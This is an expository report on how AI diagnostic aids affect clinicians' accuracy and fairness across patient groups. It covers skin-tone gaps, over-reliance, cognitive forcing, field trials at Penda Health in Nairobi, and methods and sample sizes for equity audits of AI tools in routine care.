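*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, in which 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. The main analysis covers the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care physicians who completed at least ten images. For each image, the physician typed up to three diagnoses and then saw one suggestion from an image-recognition system, which they could make their leading diagnosis, add to their list or ignore. The system named the right disease in 47% of images and was about equally accurate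 for every skin tone.

The accuracy figures in the table cover the eight diseases that made up most of the images, and the gaps cover all images. When physicians used the system, their lists could contain a fourth diagnosis.

| | Dermatologists | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct, alone | 27% | 13% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, with the system | 36% | 22% |
| Correct diagnosis on the list, alone | 37% | 17% |
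| Correct diagnosis on the list, with the system | 60% | 47% |
| Gap in leading diagnosis between light and dark skin, alone | 5 points | 3 points |
| Change in that gap with the system | No significant change | 5 points wider |

The system improved primary care physicians' performance on patients with light or dark skin, but the improvement was larger for those with light skin. The gap in the physicians' performance between the two groups therefore grew from about 3 points to about 8, although the system's advice was equally good for both.

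A difference in how often doctors take correct advice is enough to produce this result. If we ignore the few cases in which a doctor abandons a correct diagnosis, then:

gain in accuracy = share of images that only the system gets right × share of those correct suggestions that the doctor adopts

Suppose primary care physicians correctly diagnose 14% of light-skin images and 11% of dark-skin images, and the system correctly diagnoses another 40% of each that the physicians get wrong. If the physicians adopt a quarter of those correct suggestions for light skin, their accuracy rises 10 points to 24%. If they adopt only an eighth for dark skin, it rises 5 points to 16%. The gap grows from 3 points to 8. These adoption rates are invented, but they show how a fair system can lead to less equal diagnoses.

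In Northwestern University's *Racial bias exists in photo-based medical diagnosis despite AI help*, Groh attributes the difference to how physicians use the AI, not to bias in the AI itself. Groh and colleagues offer a likely explanation. When the AI suggests a disease, the doctor has to confirm it or rule it out, and generalists know less about what they can rule out on dark skin. The rash of Lyme disease, for example, typically looks like a red or pink bullseye on light skin but may be brown, black or purple on dark skin. Dermatologists have seen more of both, but a doctor who knows only the pink version may reject a correct suggestion of Lyme disease because the colour looks wrong.

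Another finding from the experiment fits this explanation, although the experiment did not test it directly. Primary care physicians who reported seeing mostly or only white patients were 7 points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin before they saw any suggestion. If missing knowledge is the cause, making the model fairer will not close the gap. Showing doctors how the suggested disease looks on dark skin might close it, but the experiment did not test that either.

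Screen layout also affected accuracy. Moving the "update my top prediction" button from the top of the list to the bottom lowered the accuracy of the leading diagnosis by 12 points among dermatologists, more than the 9-point gain from the system itself, and by 7 points among primary care physicians. Button order did not significantly change the skin-tone gap, but if a hospital changes the screen after testing a tool, its test results may no longer apply.

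These results concern diagnosis from a single photograph, without a history or an examination. Primary care physicians also said they would refer patients with dark skin to a dermatologist slightly more often than patients with light skin (by 4.4 points). In practice, some of the patients they misdiagnosed would see a dermatologist, who would be better able to correct the error.

### Biased advice in mental health emergencies

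Biased advice can lead clinicians to make unequal decisions even when their unaided decisions are equal. In the experiment reported in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians read summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency, and the clinician chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

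Without AI, clinicians were no more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men than for other men. Adam and colleagues trained a language model, GPT-2, to recommend the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, using only 2,000 short example sentences. When clinicians read its recommendations, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.25) and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for other men. If clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called for about 40% of African-American men.

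The output's influence depended on its wording. Clinicians who saw the same biased output as a flag for risk of violence, without a recommendation to call the police, showed no significant bias by race (odds ratio 1.12, 0.76 to 1.65) or religion in their decisions. The interval for race still includes 1.54, so the flags may not have removed the whole effect. With the unbiased model, a recommendation multiplied the odds of calling the police by 2.74, while a flag multiplied them by 1.57. Weaker wording therefore protects patients from bad advice partly by reducing the influence of all advice.

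The summaries stated race and religion outright, which may have put clinicians on guard. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name, accent or photograph might have revealed clinicians' existing biases.

### Following wrong advice

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong. If a model is less accurate for one group of patients, clinicians who follow it will make more mistakes with that group, which can lead to unequal care.

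In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a deliberately biased model. In 13 US states, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a biased one. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

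| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations were heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the prediction. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps for the age-based model highlighted bones, where low density is a sign of old age, instead of the lungs. This should have made the bias easy to spot, but some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. Explanations recovered 2.3 percentage points of the lost accuracy, which could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

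These results are averages over all the patients in the cases, but the bias depended on age. Wrong predictions of pneumonia from the 80-and-over model would affect old patients who did not have it. The loss for patients a model misjudges can be much larger than the average of 11 points.

Experienced clinicians resist wrong advice better, but not completely. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave readers a reason to trust the rest. If patients in poorer areas more often see a junior doctor or a generalist, over-reliance will harm them more, even with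 a model that errs equally often for everyone, though none of these trials tested this.

### Language models in diagnosis

Training doctors to question AI did not prevent over-reliance in a 2025 trial. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 14.0 points lower for diagnostic reasoning than those who had error-free recommendations (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

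Since only half the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points. If each wrong recommendation lowers accuracy by 28 points compared with a correct one, and a model is wrong 10 percentage points more often for one group, over-reliance would put accuracy for that group roughly another 2.8 points behind (0.10 × 28). The planted errors may have been more or less persuasive than a model's natural ones, so the true figure could differ a lot.

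In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (September 2026), Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro had 13 Spanish family physicians conduct 260 difficult consultations by voice with simulated patients instead of reading cases. In about half, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. After statistical adjustment, the physicians included the right disease among up to three diagnoses in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of the others.

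When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. That figure overstates over-reliance, because doctors and models often make the same mistake independently. To account for this, Cusacovich and colleagues also ran the assistant during unassisted consultations, hidden from the physicians, whose first diagnosis matched its wrong suggestion 38.8% of the time. The visible suggestions may therefore have misled physicians in about 17% of these cases, but the interval for this difference is −2.7 to 36.8 percentage points.

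The assistant raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of consultations and lowered it by 8 in the easiest. Similarly, in the checklist experiments, lists of diagnoses helped medical students with difficult cases and hindered them with easy ones. The contrast in the assistant's effects is probably exaggerated, because the researchers classed a case as hard if the unassisted physicians had done badly on it. Some of those physicians had just been unlucky, so the assisted group would have looked better on those cases even with a useless assistant. On the easy cases, some unassisted physicians' good luck would have made the assisted group look worse.

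#### Does a written chain of thought help?

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared three ways of presenting GPT-4's advice to radiologists. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with advice in one of the three formats, and gave every radiologist the same 20 cases with scans.

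| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The last column gives ranges because results varied with whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought helps physicians recognise wrong advice, whereas a list of five diagnoses makes them feel that no other is possible. The Berlin students who used a checklist that omitted the correct diagnosis were similarly overconfident.

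The table supports the conclusion about lists better than the one about reasoning. Radiologists who saw a chain of thought followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with almost no explanation. They may have done better mainly because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. They still had an advantage over radiologists who saw the other two formats after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct, but it was not significant when the researchers compared only cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. That comparison leaves out the cases where the formats differed most. GPT-4 gave a wrong diagnosis in only four of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, so the study provides little evidence about how clinicians respond to reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.

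Other evidence also suggests that explanations do little to help experts judge AI advice. In the trial in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding visual explanations raised it only to 88.5%. In the skin disease experiments in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), explanations written by a language model made lay people more likely to defer to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

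Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), physicians with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Making clinicians more sceptical of all advice would prevent some over-reliance but make this problem worse.

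None of these language-model trials compares patient groups in its main results. Spitzer and colleagues broke down their results by the radiologists' experience, computer skills and specialty, and by case difficulty. Cusacovich and colleagues recorded each simulated patient's sex and age but reported accuracy only by case difficulty and by the physicians' ability and workload. Comparing patient groups would show little in trials with six or 20 cases, because any difference between groups would be mixed up with differences between diseases. Researchers could solve this by randomly changing the patient's details within each case, as Adam and colleagues did.

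### Cognitive forcing applied to AI advice

A cognitive forcing strategy for AI advice interrupts the clinician before they can simply accept it. In the three common designs, the clinician must record an answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the advice to appear, or ask for it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared all three forcing designs. Their 199 participants were American adults recruited online, not clinicians. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it.

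| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing cut over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but on questions the AI got wrong, people without AI still did much better than those with it. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment cannot show which is best.

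Forcing also made no significant difference to overall accuracy, apparently because participants rejected more good suggestions as well as more bad ones. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. For the remaining questions, the table implies that participants were correct about 72% of the time with immediate advice and about 67% with forcing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) interprets the experiment in the same way. Forcing is therefore most useful when following a wrong suggestion does more harm than ignoring a right one, or when the AI is often wrong.

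Buçinca and colleagues checked whether the benefit depended on need for cognition, a personality trait reflecting how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (both the ingredient and its best replacement) from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which chance could explain. But on the easier task of picking the ingredient, the two groups gained almost equally (21 and 17 points), so the evidence that forcing favours people who enjoy effortful thinking depends on the stricter measure. That evidence also concerns inequality between users. A difference between doctors would lead to a gap between patient groups only if the groups saw different kinds of doctor.

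#### Attempts with clinical decisions

There is little clinical evidence on forcing, and it is less favourable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The interventions worked especially badly for people low in need for cognition, which is consistent with the result on the stricter measure in the meal experiment.

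Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared two sequences with 19 veterinary radiologists, who saw the AI's findings either at the start or after making a provisional decision. Goh and colleagues cite that study when they warn that clinicians who answer first may anchor on their own decision and refuse to be swayed by a computer. Physicians in Goh's trial and in the skin experiment did change their answers, but both trials made everyone answer first, so neither shows how the same physicians would have responded to immediate advice. In the skin experiment, doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of the images where the system was wrong. That rate of harm is much lower than in the mammogram experiment, but the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison.

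Advice that arrives late may also be less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions substantially improved diagnosis when physicians saw them before forming a first hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. If this holds for language models, having doctors answer first protects their own judgment but loses much of the AI's benefit. Whether they should answer first depends on how accurate the model is compared with the doctor, which may vary between patient groups.

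None of the three designs deals with a mistake that the doctor and the model share. Suppose the software processes the notes of the breathless woman with a blood clot and suggests a panic attack. A doctor who has already written "panic attack" will take the suggestion as confirmation, one who has to wait 30 seconds will probably spend the time agreeing with the triage note, and one who feels certain will not click the button. Forcing protects a correct first impression from a wrong suggestion, but where clinicians and the model's training records share a stereotype, the first impression is often wrong in the same direction.

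### Time and acceptance

Forcing requires time and effort from clinicians for every patient, even when the AI is right. A 30-second delay would add 15 minutes to a shift with 30 patients. Advice can take time even without forcing. The listening assistant lengthened consultations by 10.7%, or about 35 seconds, though the Spanish physicians still rated its usefulness 4.4 out of 5.

Participants in the meal experiment rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but average preference and trust did not differ significantly. Across all the designs with AI, people who trusted the AI more and liked the system better did worse on the questions the AI got wrong. A hospital that chooses the design its staff prefer may therefore choose the one with which they do worst when the AI is wrong.

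Less directive advice can also be a burden. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), some physicians saw a single recommended treatment and others saw information about several options. The researchers interpreted the written comments to mean that the options took more effort and drew attention away from the patient. Seven of the 158 people who commented wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the case, and five of the seven had seen the single recommendation. One felt "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." Less directive wording did better in the crisis-line experiment, so the better format for a busy ward remains uncertain.

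Over-reliance seen in experiments may also not carry over to clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a program could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of physicians who had not. This result could mean that the physicians weighed the assessment carefully and agreed with it, or that they ignored it.

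## Auditing AI decision support in routine care

Much of the evidence on using language models with real patients comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship but is not a doctor. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. Each time a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the notes or the diagnosis, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks it and returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow offers optional advice, and red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

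### Field studies at Penda and elsewhere

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examines the tool's introduction between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Clinicians with and without it saw patients in a total of nearly 40,000 eligible visits. Outside physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

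After a month of settling in, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

The raters judged the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be better documentation. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained a diagnostic error (kappa 0.23, where 0 is chance). Patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (P = 0.23). Penda failed to reach 61% of patients. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it.

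A larger study of patient outcomes followed from April to July 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed outcomes for 9,347 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

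Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI arm and 2.0% in the other arm. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were lower with AI, but not significantly (odds ratio 0.77, 0.55 to 1.08). The direction probably reversed because the arms had different mixes of clinics; one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI arm and 9% in the other. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Expert reviewers found appropriate diagnoses more often in the AI group's notes and attributed no serious adverse event to the tool.

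Neither study shows whether AI Consult helped different groups of patients equally. Korom and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and insurance, but their main results give a single effect for all patients. The trial found no difference in effect by age, type of condition or time of visit, but it had no subgroups for sex or income. It also excluded people who could not consent because of impaired mental capacity and people who could not be contacted afterwards.

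Splitting Korom's results by sex would have revealed little. Judging from the published confidence interval, the study could have reliably detected a difference in benefit between the sexes only if it was at least about 9 percentage points, which is larger than the average benefit of 5.5 points.

An earlier version of the tool gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024 that used this version. The advice was potentially harmful in 115 of them (7.8%). By the researchers' count, clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice and 22% of the helpful advice.

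That contrast probably exaggerates how persuasive the bad advice was. A later check of the most serious cases found mostly omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. Such a treatment stays in the final note even if the clinician ignores the advice.

Evidence from other places is more limited. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that researchers have mostly tested models on preselected patients with complete histories. Eight of the 20 studies in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* tested AI tools of various kinds in live or prospective settings, and most were at single centres. A pilot in one emergency department, *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, found that staff could use the tool safely but used it less and less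 over four weeks.

The Penda studies also provide little evidence about reasoning models. Penda preferred GPT-4o because it answered faster. In early tests, late advice often arrived after clinicians had explained the next steps to the patient, and they found it awkward to take back what they had said.

### Choosing the harm and the groups

A hospital should decide what it will measure before it switches the tool on. Swap tests can show beforehand whether changing a patient's sex or race changes the model's output, and the model's written reasoning may expose some biases. The law may also require certain checks. But only data from routine care show what happens to patients. The table lists three harms an audit could measure.

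| Harm | Patients to count | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Missed or late diagnosis | Everyone who had the disease | An earlier visit with the same symptoms and no diagnosis |
| Undertriage | Everyone given a low urgency level | Intensive care, emergency surgery or death soon afterwards |
| Untreated pain | Everyone who arrived in severe pain | No pain relief within an hour |

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing outcomes. Death matters most to patients, but it is harder to attribute to the AI than a prescription is because it has many other causes. Simulations for the Penda trial suggested that a study would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rare events such as hospital admissions and deaths.

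Patient satisfaction is a poor measure of these harms. In Korom's study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some patients probably wanted an antibiotic and were satisfied when they got it.

An audit should also count excess care. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that the tests and referrals recommended by language models in 200 cases cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians. A tool could close a gap in missed diagnoses between patient groups by recommending far more scans for everyone, which would most affect patients who pay for their own tests.

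The groups will usually include sex, age, race or ethnicity, language, disability and some measure of income. Combinations matter because comparing one characteristic at a time can hide a gap. Suppose clinicians miss 16% of diagnoses in Black women and white men, and 10% in Black men and white women. If the four groups are the same size, the miss rate is 13% for each race and each sex. In an example cited by Young and Matthews, commercial programs that guessed sex from photographs were wrong for under 1% of lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

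If auditors test every combination, about one comparison in 20 will look significant by chance. It is better to name a few combinations in advance, for defensible reasons, and to publish the results for all of them.

### Recording the first view, the advice and the final decision

If a hospital stores only the final diagnosis, it cannot tell whether the AI caused an error, failed to prevent it or gave good advice that nobody followed. The audit therefore needs to record each patient's initial diagnosis by the clinician, the AI's advice and the clinician's final diagnosis.

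| First view | AI's advice | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The advice misled the clinician |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The clinician resisted bad advice |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice corrected the clinician |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The clinician did not act on good advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The clinician and the AI made a mistake together |

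Auditors can count these patterns separately for each group. If the breathless woman with a blood clot goes home with a diagnosis of panic attack, the remedy depends on whether the AI suggested a clot. If it did, the hospital needs to find out why the doctor dismissed the suggestion. If the AI also suggested a panic attack, getting doctors to follow its advice more often would make matters worse.

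Clinics can record an AI tool's advice without showing it to clinicians. Penda did this for its comparison group by running AI Consult in "shadow mode". One patient in that group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse, died after the tool had raised several red alerts that clinicians couldn't see. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends a similar silent period for AI systems that evaluate other AI systems, before their output can affect care.

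The log should also include what appeared on the clinician's screen. Early in the Penda rollout, an infant with low oxygen died although the AI had produced red alerts about the child's breathing. The clinician had access to the tool, but alerts were not reliably visible then, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen them.

Clinicians' first views change as they learn. Among Penda's clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the comparison group. An audit that compared only first and final decisions would miss this improvement, as well as any decline in first views if clinicians came to rely on the tool.

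Asking clinicians to commit to a first diagnosis takes time. It is also a cognitive forcing strategy, so it may change the behaviour that the audit is meant to observe. Penda mostly avoided these problems by using notes that clinicians had to write anyway.

Reviewers must then judge which decisions were right, ideally without knowing whether the clinician had AI. Language models could do some of this judging cheaply. In Korom's study, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about errors in history-taking slightly more often than physicians agreed with one another. But it estimated a 22% reduction in treatment errors, while physicians found 13%. A model from the same company as the tool may favour the kind of notes the tool encourages. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a trial with 66 emergency physicians in San Diego that measured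 experts' agreement with a model's judgments about sepsis care, which is a useful safeguard. An equity audit should check this agreement for each patient group.

### Comparing gaps before and after

Gaps change for many reasons, so a before-and-after comparison needs clinics that did not get the tool:

estimated effect on the gap = (gap after − gap before) with AI − (gap after − gap before) without AI

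Suppose the gap in missed diagnoses falls from 4 points to 3 in clinics that introduce AI, and from 4 points to 2.5 in clinics that don't. The estimated effect of the AI is then −1 − (−1.5) = +0.5 points, so the gap in the AI clinics would probably have narrowed more without the tool.

The comparison is fairer if early access to the tool is randomised. A hospital group that can't train everyone at once could introduce it clinic by clinic in random order. Every clinic eventually gets the tool, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Penda's rollout shows that an organisation can randomise as part of ordinary quality improvement.

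Penda randomised clinicians who shared buildings, and one clinician commented that the better notes had influenced colleagues who didn't have the tool. Such influence would make the AI look less effective than it was. Randomising whole clinics reduces the problem, but the audit then needs more patients, because patients within a clinic resemble one another.

An audit should cover a long enough period to show how use of the tool changes. In Penda's first month, treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool, a difference that chance could explain. The reduction reached 13% after managers had coached clinicians and shown them how often they left red alerts unresolved. In the emergency department pilot, however, use declined. If use falls faster in clinics that serve poorer patients, a gap in outcomes could appear months after an audit found none.

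### Diseases that nobody tests for

Hospitals can record a diagnosis as missed only if somebody eventually makes it. A group that gets few tests can therefore appear to get excellent care. In this invented example, 100 patients in each column have a blood clot in the lungs.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the first visit | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| Found at a later visit | 5 | 3 | 15 |
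| Never found | 5 | 37 | 10 |
| Real rate of missed or late diagnosis | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Rate in the records | 5.3% | 4.8% | 16.7% |

Before the hospital introduces the AI, Group B appears to do slightly better than Group A, although Group B's real rate is four times as high. The AI then prompts doctors to order more scans, and Group B's real rate falls from 40% to 25%. Its recorded rate more than triples, however, because doctors now find clots that would have gone unnoticed. A hospital relying on its records might therefore withdraw the AI even though it was helping.

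The untested group can be large. In the Penda trial, clinicians classified about half of the eligible patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, but only 5.8% of those at-risk patients in the comparison group and 5.1% in the AI group had a diabetes test. The records cannot show how many of the others had the disease. More testing can quickly increase the number of detected cases, even if the disease has not become more common. One tool in the emergency medicine review led to the detection of eight times as many hepatitis C cases through opportunistic screening.

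Auditors can reduce this bias by comparing how often patients with the same symptoms get a test, and by searching other hospitals' records and death registers for later diagnoses. The most direct method is to offer a safe test to a random sample of patients, whatever the clinician or the AI recommends. That costs money and inconveniences people who are mostly well, so it suits blood tests better than scans that involve radiation.

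Phone calls can find patients who never came back, but only those who answer. Penda's routine calls reached 39% of patients. The trial lost fewer than 1% to follow-up because its staff kept calling. But it had excluded people it would be unable to contact, so its low dropout rate gives no information about the patients who are hardest to reach.

### Incomplete records of who patients are

An audit by race or language depends on data that many clinics don't have. The study of 576 American practices by Roberts and colleagues drew on a programme with seven regional teams, four of which could not supply results by race because their practices lacked accurate data. The racial comparisons also required a minimum number of both Black and white patients at each practice, which excluded practices where nearly all patients were of one race.

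Many records that list a patient's race list it incorrectly, which tends to make gaps between racial groups look smaller. Disability is even harder to audit for, because a record may include a diagnosis such as cerebral palsy but not the patient's need for more time to speak.

The best remedy for missing race or language data is to ask patients, explain why and let them decline. Until the data improve, auditors should report patients whose race or language is unknown as a separate group. Leaving them out could exclude people who arrived too ill to answer or could not understand the question. Guessing race from names and addresses is sometimes good enough for a rough overall estimate, but it puts some patients in the wrong group, and the guesses should not be entered in their medical records.

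### Calibrated scores and unequal treatment

A risk score is calibrated across groups if patients with the same score have the outcome equally often, regardless of group. Developers often cite calibration as evidence of fairness. DeepSeek's triage levels were nearly calibrated across women and men, but when two patients differed only in gender and name, the model more often rated the woman as less urgent.

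This can happen when the outcome reflects biased care. Suppose a hospital has admitted 30% of men and 20% of women with identical notes about chest pain because its doctors took the women less seriously. A model that gives each man a 30% chance of admission and each woman a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated, but it scores every woman lower than a man with the same notes. If doctors use the score to decide whom to admit, its predictions will match next year's records too.

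Even with an unbiased outcome, a tool can't satisfy every definition of fairness. Young and Matthews cite a proof by Chouldechova that several common definitions conflict when a disease is more common in one group. Suppose the disease affects 200 of 1,000 patients in Group A and 100 of 1,000 in Group B. An alert catches 80% of the cases in both groups, and half of the patients it flags in each group are ill. It therefore flags 160 healthy patients in Group A and 80 in Group B, which is 20% of all healthy patients in Group A and 9% in Group B.

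Equalising false alarm rates would require either catching a smaller share of cases in one group or letting an alert mean different things for different patients. The choice depends on which mistake does more harm. For a blood clot in the lungs, most people would accept unequal false alarm rates to keep the rates of missed cases equal.

### Advice that clinicians follow for some patients

Fair advice can lead to unequal care if clinicians follow it more often for some patients, as primary care physicians apparently did with skin disease on light and dark skin. Auditors should therefore report, for each group, how often clinicians rejected good advice and how often they accepted bad advice, because a single override rate doesn't separate these errors.

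For example, Agweyu and colleagues published counts by age from the 2024 review at Penda. By these counts, clinicians followed harmful advice for 13 of 15 patients aged 40 to 59, but for only 25 of 56 aged 18 to 39. The older group is very small and nobody planned the comparison, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, a difference like this should send an auditor back to the individual cases.

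Overrides are often correct. In some of the 2024 consultations, the model misread clinical measurements, for example by treating an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although it is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude. A clinician may also skip a recommended test because the patient cannot pay for it, and about 44% of the visits in Korom's study were paid for in cash. The hospital would then see an override without knowing that price was the reason. Having clinicians choose from a short list of reasons would help, provided the list included cost and the patient's wishes.

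### How many patients an audit needs

To compare two groups of equal size, the number of patients needed in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. If clinicians miss 10% of diagnoses in one group and 13% in the other, the required sample is 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.1131) ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,770 patients per group.

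Marginalised groups are usually smaller. If the group with the 13% rate makes up a tenth of patients, the larger group's term in the brackets is divided by nine, and n becomes the size of the smaller group. The audit then needs about 1,070 patients from the smaller group, which is fewer than before, but about 10,700 patients in total, which is three times as many.

Detecting a change in the gap takes far more patients, because the auditor has to estimate four rates instead of two. The table assumes a constant 10% rate in the larger group and equal numbers of patients before and after the change.

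| What the audit must detect | Total patients, equal groups | Total patients, smaller group a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| A gap of 3 points | 3,540 | 10,700 |
| The gap closing completely | 13,400 | 38,900 |
| The gap falling by half | 55,100 | 164,000 |

The lower two rows also apply to a randomised comparison of patients treated with and without AI over the same period. If the audit uses the formula with both earlier data and comparison clinics, the totals roughly quadruple, which is another reason to randomise.

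For missed diagnoses, these figures refer to patients who have the disease. If one breathless patient in 50 has a clot in the lungs, finding 10,700 patients with clots means following 535,000 breathless patients. Few hospitals could do this alone. Hospitals could pool their data or audit a more common harm. If pain went untreated in 40% of one group and 50% of another, about 385 patients per group would be enough.

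Patients of the same clinician also tend to have similar outcomes, so each patient adds less information. The Penda trial multiplied its sample size by 1.5 to allow for this. The increase needed to measure a gap between groups may be smaller, since a careless clinician who sees both groups raises the error rate in both.

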